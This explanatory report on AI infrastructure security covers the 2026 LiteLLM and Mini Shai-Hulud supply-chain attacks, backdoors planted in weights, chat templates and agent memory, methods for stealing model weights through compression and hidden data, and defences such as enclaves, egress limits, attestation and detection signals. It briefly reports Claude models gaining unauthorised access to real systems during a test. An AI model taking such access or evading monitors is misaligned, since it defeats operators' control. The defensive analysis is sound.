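The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 was the second that year. TeamPCP, a group that Google also calls UNC6780 and classes as criminal, carried out the first attack on 24 March. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how the group moved from one project to the next. On 19 March, the group used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a program that checks software for known security flaws. Over the next three days, it released a worm that stole npm publishing tokens and used them to put malware into more than 40 other packages. The group then compromised tools from Checkmarx, a security company, on 23 March, LiteLLM the next day, and Telnyx, a package for telephone services, on 27 March.

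LiteLLM's automated release process ran the Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in that process. It didn't pin Trivy to a known version, all its steps shared one environment, and it used long-lived keys to publish LiteLLM. Because the environment was shared, Trivy could read credentials meant for other steps, including the publishing keys. The attackers apparently took those keys and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's public source code, so customers who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

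In the first version, the malware ran when a program used LiteLLM's gateway component. The second version added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM. According to Datadog, the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other servers, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from automated build jobs. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It then installed a background service, disguised as a system monitor, that kept checking for new code from the attackers. If it found a usable Kubernetes credential, it could also start containers with high privileges and spread through the cluster.

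Uninstalling LiteLLM would therefore have left the background service running, and the attackers would still have had the stolen credentials. Datadog advises victims to replace every credential the affected program could reach and to rebuild critical systems. It also tells them to check any software they recently published from an exposed machine, because the attackers could have used the victims' publishing keys to infect the victims' customers.

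LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI runs the registry and publishes a timeline of the uploads and reports, so its figure is probably more accurate. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day. A company that checked only the first 40 minutes could miss an infected machine.

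PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned, so they fetched the latest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pinned its packages.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since automated build jobs may download the same package many times a day. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian police estimate that the whole TeamPCP campaign hit more than 1,000. Both figures can be right, because attackers may not have used every organisation's exposed credentials.

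The malware was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug made it start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone using the project owner's account then closed the public discussion of the malware, and that hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with junk.

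Trend Micro argues that the attackers would still be quietly stealing secrets if they had written better code, but that may be too pessimistic. When TeamPCP published the malicious Telnyx versions three days later, PyPI received the first report within 1 hour and 45 minutes and quarantined Telnyx within 3 hours and 42 minutes, though many researchers were already looking for the group's work.

PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore very recent releases, such as those less than three days old. A three-day delay would have kept out both malicious packages, but it doesn't help against malware that stays hidden for longer. Unless developers make exceptions, it also delays urgent security fixes.

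### From stolen keys to other companies

The malicious releases were available for hours, but the stolen credentials remained useful until their owners replaced them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that TeamPCP made money from the credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Google also warned that an intruder who gets into a company through an AI package could use the company's own models to find and copy sensitive documents, but it did not report that TeamPCP had done this.

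Police put the total stolen in the whole campaign at more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran banda de hackers* (2026) describes how a Google analyst infiltrated the group and reported on its stolen credentials. Google then warned Amazon and Microsoft, which could revoke credentials before the group used them.

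Infobae lists OpenAI, GitHub and the European Commission among the organisations that TeamPCP reached. SC Media's *Google had undercover analyst inside TeamPCP hacking group* adds Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data. These lists give little information about the damage, since a company can count as affected because one developer's laptop leaked a token. OpenAI's inclusion therefore isn't evidence that anyone reached its models.

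Police in Western Australia arrested two men in August. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the pair of 14 offences in total and that police call TeamPCP a "highly organised syndicate". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Help Net Security that TeamPCP was neither a state group nor an organised crime group in the usual sense, and not especially sophisticated. He thinks its strength was quickly using techniques that other people had published. If he is right, a state-linked group could do the same, and would have less reason to draw attention to itself than TeamPCP, which renamed 44 of Aqua Security's internal code repositories to boast of the break-in.

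### Restarting through a coding assistant

In May 2026, TeamPCP found a way to stay on developers' computers after the developers removed the malicious package. Its new worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, infected more than 170 npm and PyPI packages from 11 May, according to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*. They included packages from the French AI developer Mistral AI and from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* adds Guardrails AI, which developers use to check models' answers. In another wave, on 19 May, the attackers used one hijacked account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, according to a count that SANS Internet Storm Center attributes to three security companies.

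(The worm's name comes from Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm that infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. News reports often blame TeamPCP for that one too, but Eriksen says it only copied the worm and that nobody knows who wrote the original.)

Both the assistant Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing software, read settings files that can list commands to run automatically. Developers use these commands for tasks such as preparing a project when they open it. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm added a command to these files to start itself. Even if a developer deleted the infected package and restarted the computer, the malware would run again the next time they opened the assistant.

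A settings file in the developer's own account affects only that developer. The worm also wrote settings files into projects, which developers share through GitHub. OpenSourceMalware found that the worm went through every repository the victim's account could access and changed up to fifty branches (parallel versions of the code) in each. A colleague who downloaded and opened one of those branches could start the worm without installing a malicious package. The first victim might also reinfect a new laptop by downloading the project again.

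The worm persisted in an AI tool without altering the AI model or prompting it to act. The program around the model ran the command because it was in the program's settings, and Visual Studio Code did the same with no AI involved. OpenSourceMalware notes that TeamPCP copied the Visual Studio Code method from an earlier campaign and added the Claude Code version.

The May attacks also weakened one of the defences PyPI had recommended a month earlier. PyPI had advised projects to replace permanent publishing keys with short-lived ones that an approved automated process obtains for each release, so that a thief can't store them for later. Expel reports that Mini Shai-Hulud hijacked such processes on GitHub to create its own publishing keys. Short-lived keys still limit how long a thief can use them, but they don't show that a release is legitimate if an attacker controls the process that publishes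 it.

### PCPJack

On 28 April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found malware that begins by removing TeamPCP's tools from the victim's machine. According to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*, it deletes the rival group's programs and containers, installs its own, and reports to its operator whether it has replaced TeamPCP. It also steals credentials, which led the researchers to drop their brief suspicion that someone was cleaning up infected machines as a public service.

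PCPJack spreads through websites with known flaws and services left open to the internet, rather than through packages. Those services include the Ray clusters that criminals had used for mining. To find targets, it downloads lists of website names from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers often use as training data. Like the ShadowRay attackers, it submits a job to a Ray cluster. The job collects credentials and installs the worm. Depending on its privileges, PCPJack keeps its access through a background service or a scheduled task that checks every five minutes whether the worm is still running.

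On the same server, the researchers found a second set of tools that collects credentials for more than 30 services, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither set mines cryptocurrency, which SentinelLABS considers unusual for attacks of this kind. Without a miner, the infection is harder to notice. If another thief had already removed TeamPCP's known tools, a company that searched for them after the March attacks might also have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

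SentinelLABS has no direct evidence of who wrote PCPJack, but it suspects a former TeamPCP member because PCPJack's targets resemble those of the group's early campaigns.

### Changes to the model itself

All of this malware consists of ordinary programs, which security software can look for. An intruder who can write to an operator's model storage can also change how a model behaves. The usual method is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

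Such an intruder can alter the weights themselves by training the model further and swapping the files. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task, is easier to replace unnoticed, and a check of the main weights wouldn't reveal the swap. The prompt template, a short piece of code that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads, is even easier to change, and an intruder can use it to add an instruction that the user never sees. Many AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with other software) also keep notes from one session to the next. An intruder who plants a false note can influence every later session that retrieves it.

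A backdoored model gives an intruder less than a backdoored server does, because a model can only produce output and can't open a connection to the intruder or read files by itself. The intruder gains something only if other software or a person acts on that output. An agent with access to email and company documents might follow a hidden instruction to send a file to an outside address. A programming assistant might write code with a flaw that the intruder knows how to exploit. A chatbot with no tools and no access to private data could give users false answers or bad links, but there is little secret information for it to leak.

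Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, tested altered templates on 18 open models from seven families, using four serving programs and leaving the models' weights unchanged. When a question contained the trigger, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. A second kind of altered template made the models include a link chosen by the attacker in more than 80% of attempts. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent, so a company that tested the model on ordinary questions before using it would have noticed nothing. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on the largest site for sharing open models. However, a person could have spotted the change by comparing the template with the developer's original, because templates are readable text.

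Changing the weights takes more work, but an attacker may be able to do it without breaking into the serving system. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included malicious documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents.

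People had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would protect the largest models. The experiment is good evidence against that assumption, but producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and useless for espionage. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents could teach a much larger model to leak information or write subtly flawed code. The result matters here because an intruder who can add documents to a developer's training data could affect its future models as well as the current one.

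Finding a backdoor is difficult because the defender doesn't know the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that searches for possible triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of those examples, then tests pieces of the fragments as triggers. A real trigger changes the model's internal activity and predictions in a recognisable way, so the scanner can rank the candidates without knowing what the backdoor does.

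The team tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and recovered working triggers in several kinds of backdoor. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who only sends requests to a provider can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It works less well on backdoors that make a model write varied but insecure code, a type of backdoor a spy might prefer. The tested models are also far smaller than the leading ones. Recovering a trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, but because of these limits, a clean result is only weak evidence that a large model has none.

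An operator can detect changes to files much more easily after recording a fingerprint of the correct versions, which is a short number calculated from their contents. Altering even one weight changes the fingerprint. Fingerprinting doesn't help if the files were already compromised when they arrived, and it covers templates and adapters only if the operator fingerprints those too.

No publicly known espionage case has involved a deliberately altered model. The attacks on AI components that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in May used malicious packages and malicious "skills", add-ons that let the AI agent OpenClaw do new tasks. The harmful part was hidden code that ran on the user's machine. Few organisations check their models for backdoors, which may partly explain the lack of known cases. But intruders also have little need to alter models while stolen keys and ordinary malware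 work so well.

### What each kind of access survives

The table compares the packages and altered models with the credentials that TeamPCP stole. The entries are inferred from how each method works, because nobody has tested all the methods in one real system.

| What the intruder has left or taken | Restart | Rebuild | New credentials | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package that the recipe still installs | Survives | Survives | Survives, and may steal the new ones | Survives |
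| Background program installed by a package | Survives | Usually removed | Survives, and may steal the new ones | Survives |
| Command in a shared project's assistant settings | Survives | Survives if developers reuse the project | Survives | Survives |
| Stolen credential | Survives | Survives | Removed | Survives, unless it belonged to the old model's provider |
| Altered weights or adapter | Survives | Survives if the server reloads the same files | Survives | Removed, unless the new model builds on the old files |
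| Altered prompt template | Survives | Survives if the server reloads it | Survives | Survives only if the operator reuses the template |
| False note in an agent's memory | Survives | Survives if the operator keeps the memory | Survives | Usually survives |

Operators tend to store weights, templates and agent memory separately from the server's software so that they can rebuild the server without losing them. An intruder's changes to them therefore also survive a rebuild. Agent memory is the most durable of the three because it is text that any later model can read. If a company replaces a suspect model with a competitor's and imports the old agent's notes, it may import the intruder's instructions with them.

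Replacing credentials removes only one of the seven, and even that can fail while malware is still running, as on the RAGFlow server. But removing the malware first gives the thief more time to use the old keys. If the company can tolerate an interruption, it can revoke the old keys immediately and issue new ones only after the rebuild.

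## Limiting what an intruder can reach and carry out

Malicious packages, stolen keys and unpatched appliances give intruders so many ways in that no company can count on keeping them all out. A company can still limit how much of value an intruder can reach and how quickly they can take it. Some of these measures protect model weights much better than they protect keys and conversations.

### Fewer copies and separate networks

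Each machine that holds the weights is one more place to steal them from. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for developers who expect attacks by the most capable states (SL5 on RAND's scale of protection). It would keep the weights only in "weight enclaves", small networks for jobs that need the weights themselves, such as training a model, running it and studying its internal workings. Other research systems stay outside, including the machines on which AI models run their own experiments. Computers in an enclave run only programs that staff have tested and signed. An intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop would therefore reach a network with no weights on it, and couldn't simply copy a hacking tool into an enclave and run it.

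This would be less convenient for researchers, who could no longer write and test code interactively alongside the weights. Each enclave would also have to fit in one facility, with no direct network link to any other. Anything too large for its low-bandwidth outgoing connection would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these limits might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They suggest carrying each day's updates between sites on physical media, but call the idea speculative.

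The enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet (an air gap). Traffic between its sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. An air gap would have seriously hindered the intruders at the LiteLLM gateway and the RAGFlow server, who sent what they collected to outside machines.

It would also cut off the customers. The draft assumes a laboratory whose most valuable model is used mainly for the laboratory's own research. A commercial service needs some outside connection to answer the public, so it can restrict that connection but can't remove it.

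Separation also depends on correct setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. A spy could have used the same misconfiguration, although these incidents did not involve espionage.

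### Narrower keys and a second person's approval

If the GitHub token stolen from LiteLLM had covered a single repository, the intruder could have opened only that one. The leaked master key that led to the token would have been useless by October if it had expired after a day.

Short-lived keys don't stop an intruder who is still inside, as the RAGFlow case showed. The company also has to run a system that continually issues new keys. If renewal fails, services stop working. An intruder who controls the system can also issue keys to themselves, as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm did with publishing keys.

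A company can require two people for the most sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how this works for access to model weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing a two-person rule with cryptography, by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. The hijacked administrator account described earlier could unlock encrypted weights by editing one access rule. Either version of the two-person rule would help against this if it also covered changes to the access rules.

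The weak point of two-person approval is that the second person may approve whatever a familiar colleague asks for. An intruder might also control both accounts. Two-person approval does little against someone who has taken over an inference server, because the server loads the weights whenever it starts, without anyone's approval. According to the general US government guidance on which the draft builds, it also delays urgent fixes.

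### How long it takes to copy a model

An egress limit restricts where a system may send data, or how much. A limit on the amount suits model weights unusually well because the files are so large. The arithmetic is simple:

copying time = size ÷ rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

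The slower rate gives the defender 93 days to notice the intruder. If the defender has a constant 2% chance of detecting the intruder each day, the intruder has about a 15% chance (0.98^93) of staying hidden that long. The table applies the same assumption to other cases.

| What the thief copies | Total rate | Time needed | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Over 99% |
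| 1 terabyte | 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 83% |
| 1 terabyte | 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 15% |
| The same file, compressed to a quarter | 1 megabit per second | 23 days | 63% |
| The same file, compressed to a sixteenth | 1 megabit per second | 5.8 days | 89% |

As the last two rows show, compression can undo much of the benefit. Operators already compress models, but only as far as they can without making them slow or inaccurate. A thief can compress the model further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it with more training elsewhere.

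In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report compressing a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, about 16-fold. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They conclude that thieves could achieve 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss.

Their results for larger models are less convincing. When they compressed the 7-billion-weight version to slightly under a tenth of its size, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing gives about 25%. They had given that model only a twentieth as much repair training, so more might have helped. For a 70-billion-weight model, they inferred that extreme compression might work from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but they didn't run a repaired model. A developer would still be unwise to set its limit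 on outgoing data by the full size of its files.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how much compression would help a thief who hides the data in a chatbot's ordinary answers, using a very large number of fake accounts. They assumed a model of about 3.6 terabytes. Under the assumptions most favorable to the thief, a text-only service would leak roughly 600 megabytes a day. Stealing the uncompressed model would take over 16 years, while stealing a copy compressed to a thirty-second of its size would take about 188 days. If the service also sent images, stealing the compressed copy would take less than four days.

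Brown and colleagues assume that the daily chance of detection is only 0.1%, a figure they call "highly situational". At that rate, the 188-day theft has an 83% chance of success. If the daily chance of detection were 2%, the theft would have about a 2% chance of success. The result therefore depends at least as much on how well the defender monitors the system as on how far the thief can compress the file.

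### Parallel routes and uneven detection

A limit on each connection is not enough if the intruder can use many connections. A hundred machines, each limited to 1 megabit per second, can together send a terabyte in about 22 hours. The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving the place where the weights are stored.

Extra copies cause the same problem. If ten data centres hold the same model and each may send 1 megabit per second, an intruder in all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 9.3 days. If each site had an independent 2% daily chance of detecting the intruder, the overall chance of staying hidden would still be about 15%. But the sites probably share the same monitoring software and security team, so a method that escapes notice at one may well escape notice at all of them. In that case, the chance of staying hidden rises to 83%.

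The constant 2% daily chance of detection is a simplification, and it is optimistic compared with Mandiant's data. It implies that defenders detect half of all intruders within 34 days, but Mandiant's median for espionage was 122 days. That median would correspond to a daily chance of about 0.6%, and at that rate an intruder would stay hidden for the whole 93 days about 59% of the time.

The daily chance of detection isn't constant in practice either. An intruder who fills a connection for weeks is more conspicuous than one who only listens, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores this. But a defender may also have a blind spot that doesn't shrink with time. Suppose half of all victims have a 4% daily chance of detecting the theft and the other half have none, because the intruder is on a device that nobody monitors. The average chance on the first day is still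 2%, but about 51% of the intruders would last 93 days instead of 15%. The BRICKSTORM intrusions, on appliances that couldn't run security software, suggest that such blind spots are common.

Unlike a limit on the rate, a limit on the total amount of data leaving a data centre doesn't depend on detecting the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. This protection is much stronger, but the service has to fit its answers to customers within the same limit.

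### Making room for customers

In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that limiting how much data can be uploaded might prevent an intruder from stealing a model's weights, because text takes up so little space. Its example is a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on earth, or about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to one-tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model.

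To compress text that much, the operator would run a weaker model outside the protected site and train it to imitate the strong one. The weaker model can guess most of each answer, so the protected site has to send only enough information to correct the guesses. In a small experiment, this method compressed the answers to less than 1 bit per token. Redwood Research thought reaching one-tenth of a bit would need further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights.

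A limit on total output protects smaller, widely used models less well. If the model were 4 terabytes and its customers wanted the same number of words, the answers at 1 bit per token would take up 25 times as much space as the weights. The limit would then no longer rule out theft, but it could still hinder a thief, because genuine answers would fill most of the allowance and customers might notice if someone tampered with many of them.

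The post estimates about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop any non-physical theft, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without that guarantee. Its author wrote that he wasn't a security expert.

Other methods also reduce the amount of data that leaves the enclave. A model often writes long reasoning that the user doesn't need to see, and Thiergart and colleagues propose removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the strongest models could answer only short questions from a weaker model outside, which would then write the full reply. The reply might lose some quality.

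An operator can also check whether the model's answers carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes estimating how likely it is that the model actually generated each token. An intruder who hides data in the text has to change some of the tokens, so the check puts an upper bound on how much could have leaked that way. It doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, because those answers would be genuine.

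These limits don't stop an intruder from using the model on the victim's machines. Redwood Research considers such use less harmful than theft of the whole model but still potentially very serious. The intruder could also try to train a smaller model there and steal that instead, though the training would occupy many accelerators for some time and might attract attention.

Such limits protect smaller models much less, since an intruder could copy out a 10-gigabyte model in about 22 hours at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that developers need other protections when it isn't.

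### Rebuilt machines and partial copies

Some operators erase their servers on a schedule and rebuild them from clean images. If an operator rebuilds every week and the intruder has nothing that survives a rebuild, such as a stolen key, no foothold lasts longer than seven days. In that time, an intruder copying data at 1 megabit per second could take about 76 gigabytes. Most of the work is in preparation, since the operator has to store needed data elsewhere and be able to restart each service without interrupting customers.

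But the intruder keeps those 76 gigabytes. Weights normally stay the same for as long as the operator serves the model, so an intruder who gets back in can resume copying where they stopped. Redwood Research proposed regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that fragments copied in different weeks would no longer fit together.

Brown and colleagues tested one version of this idea and found that an attacker could, with little computation, undo the rearrangement well enough to reuse a single layer of a small model. Restoring the whole model was much harder, so the method may slow a thief down, but it is not yet dependable. The same team also tried training a model so that its weights compressed less well, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder.

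They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the operator stored that copy. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, though the team didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. It could help a developer work out which site leaked, though not prevent the theft. The developer would need to examine the stolen weights, which it couldn't do if a government ran them on a closed network.

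### Why the same limit doesn't protect keys and conversations

With outbound traffic limited to 1 megabit per second, an intruder would need three months to copy out a terabyte, but less than a thousandth of a second to copy out a provider key, which is about a hundred characters long.

Prompts and documents are nearly as small. A page of 500 words takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the same connection could carry some 3.6 million pages a day. Even a limit a thousand times lower would let out 3,600 pages a day. That would barely hinder a spy who wanted one ministry's questions to its assistant, or someone copying research notes. Any volume limit low enough to stop them would also keep the service from answering its customers.

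A case at Anthropic shows how little data such a theft involves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data. An egress limit wouldn't have stopped them, because they could use the model through its normal API.

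Rules about destinations are more useful here. A gateway needs to contact only a handful of model providers and the company's own systems, so its operator can block every other address. This block could have stopped the malicious LiteLLM package of March 2026 from sending credentials to its look-alike web address. It wouldn't have stopped UNC6508's email-forwarding rule, because an email service has to send messages to strangers. Staff also have to update the list of allowed addresses whenever a provider changes its own, and an intruder may be able to send data out through an allowed service.

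A company can also reduce what there is to steal. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, an intruder who arrives later can't read the older ones, though investigators will also have less evidence. It can give each application its own key with a spending cap, so that a thief who gets one key can't run up a bill on all of them.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing shields a server's memory even from the server's administrators. It usually comes with attestation, a proof signed by the hardware that shows which software the server is running.

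As a server starts, its hardware measures the software and signs the result with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. A key service or a customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If both checks pass, the key service sends the key to the weights, or the customer sends the prompt. A stolen administrator password is not enough to unlock the weights on another machine, because that machine couldn't produce the right proof. Unlike an egress limit, this protects small secrets as well as large ones, at least while they are in the server's memory.

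Attestation shows that a machine started with the approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. An intruder could exploit a bug in an approved server to run commands inside the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related gap, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to get data out. They suggest allowing only fixed sets of operations that have been checked together. Outside the protected machine, prompts also pass through applications, gateways and logs that may not have this protection.

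Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so compromising that processor also puts the accelerator at risk. They would prefer an accelerator that can block access from the rest of the machine on its own, as a 2024 research design does. Such features take years to develop, and a developer that wants them has to persuade chip makers while the next chips are still being designed.

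Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000 to build. With it, they recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues likewise write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

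That reply is reasonable when the intruders are hackers abroad, who can't attach a device to a server in someone else's building. It is less satisfying for a customer who wants protection from the company that runs the machines, because that company's staff can open them. So can a technician recruited by a spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response, but would still keep the machines in shielded racks behind guarded doors and allow nobody near them alone.

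### What Anthropic says it has deployed

Anthropic announced its first egress limits in May 2025, together with Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new controls, and Anthropic called them "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest. Most of the others, such as requiring two-person approval and letting only approved programs run on staff computers, followed established practice at other security-conscious companies.

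Anthropic expected the limits to become strict enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, but it didn't say they could already stop a theft. It gave no figure for the rate, which outsiders would need for the arithmetic above but an attacker could also use. It did say that setting limits helped its staff detect and respond to intrusions, because they first had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why.

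Anthropic's 2025 controls were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies, most insiders and state hackers who attack many organisations, but explicitly not state programmes that target Anthropic in particular. Anthropic also required partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, since copies on their machines are just as useful to a thief.

Anthropic wrote at the time that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, the company listed several ambitious projects it might take on in February 2026, including a small trial of isolated networks and a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen the trial and a method for checking which weights produced an answer, but the confidential-computing study was not among the projects it announced.

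In May it postponed the first phase of the trial from the middle of the month to the end of September to free people for more immediate security work. It also said initial discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years.

By 19 October Anthropic was more positive. It had built prototype environments and run its own work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, though it hasn't published the result. It had spent little effort on the physical security that such a network would need. It plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" but hasn't said whether those models would serve customers or only its own staff. It has begun using other controls from the trial.

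The second project produced a working prototype that checks whether live answers came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic mainly wants to use it to find out whether someone has secretly altered or replaced a model, but the same kind of check could help detect data hidden in answers. As part of the work, Anthropic began signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems. So far the signatures have revealed one fault, which was harmless.

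These are Anthropic's own descriptions, and it withholds some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers. They are more believable because they include delays and doubts, but they don't include how long it would take to copy one of its models today. Anthropic set a target of July 2027 for a broader round of improvements, including better physical security at its data centres.

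## Finding an intruder and making sure the access is gone

Limits on outgoing data give a defender time, but that time only helps if somebody notices the intruder. Intruders on an AI server are hard to notice because they do many of the same things as its administrators, such as reading settings, starting programs and contacting other machines. They are also hard to remove, since one overlooked key can let them carry on.

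### Signals on an AI server

A gateway mainly routes requests, so it rarely needs to open a command line or download a program. The LiteLLM gateway began doing both after intruders took it over. Microsoft considers this the earliest strong signal in that case, and an alert on it might have come before the intruders copied the gateway's database.

Reads of stored secrets are another useful sign. A gateway receives its keys and passwords when it starts, and other programs on the machine seldom need to look them up afterwards. Microsoft suggests looking for commands that combine a search tool, a place where secrets are kept and a sensitive word. Searching for every command that contains "key" or "token" would produce too many matches, especially on an AI server, where a token is also a piece of text that the model processes.

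To keep access after a restart, an intruder usually has to change something on the machine, such as a start-up file, a scheduled task or the list of keys accepted for login. These rarely change on a well-run server, so staff can check each change against their record of planned work. Unusual outbound connections also stand out, because a gateway has few legitimate destinations. Microsoft also advises companies to log DNS look-ups, which turn website names into addresses, because intruders can hide messages in the names.

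Suspicious behaviour differs from server to server. A workflow engine such as Kestra starts scripts all day, so an alert that works well on a gateway would go off constantly there. A workflow that starts inspecting other containers' settings is more suspicious. On the RAGFlow server, installing the hidden code started new programs, but capturing keys afterwards did not, because the code ran inside the application. A defender who missed the installation would have had to spot the altered start-up file or an occasional outgoing message.

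Mandiant recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead of relying on lists of known malware and attacker addresses, because attackers change both quickly. This requires a record of what is normal. If the company makes that record after the intruder arrives, the intruder's activity becomes part of it.

Decoys avoid this problem. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends deception technology for monitoring. For example, a company could put a fake administrator key among the gateway's settings. No legitimate program would use the key, so any attempt to use it would almost certainly mean that someone had read the settings. But a spy who only wanted to read prompts might never try it.

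### How much it helps to combine signals

Suppose a company runs 10,000 machines, and one signal gives a false alarm on 1% of them each day. Staff would have to check 100 false alerts a day and would probably soon stop checking them carefully. If the company instead waits for two independent signals on the same machine on the same day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 1% of 1%, or one false alert a day.

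Requiring both signals also makes the company miss more intruders. If each signal has an 80% chance of catching an active intruder, the chance that both will is 64%. The trade may still be worthwhile because, with one compromised machine among the 10,000, about two in five combined alerts would be real, compared with only about one in 126 single-signal alerts.

In practice, signals are rarely independent. An engineer who updates a gateway may open a command line, edit a start-up file and download software from an unfamiliar address within a few minutes. If half of the first signal's false alarms also set off the second, the company gets 50 false alerts a day instead of one. Microsoft says that a single match may be administrative work and that combinations deserve more confidence, but it also tells companies to adjust its searches to allow for approved maintenance. That adjustment could also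 hide an intruder who has an administrator's account.

False alarms also bunch together in time. An update to every machine could cause thousands in one afternoon, and staff would be unlikely to notice an intruder who acted then.

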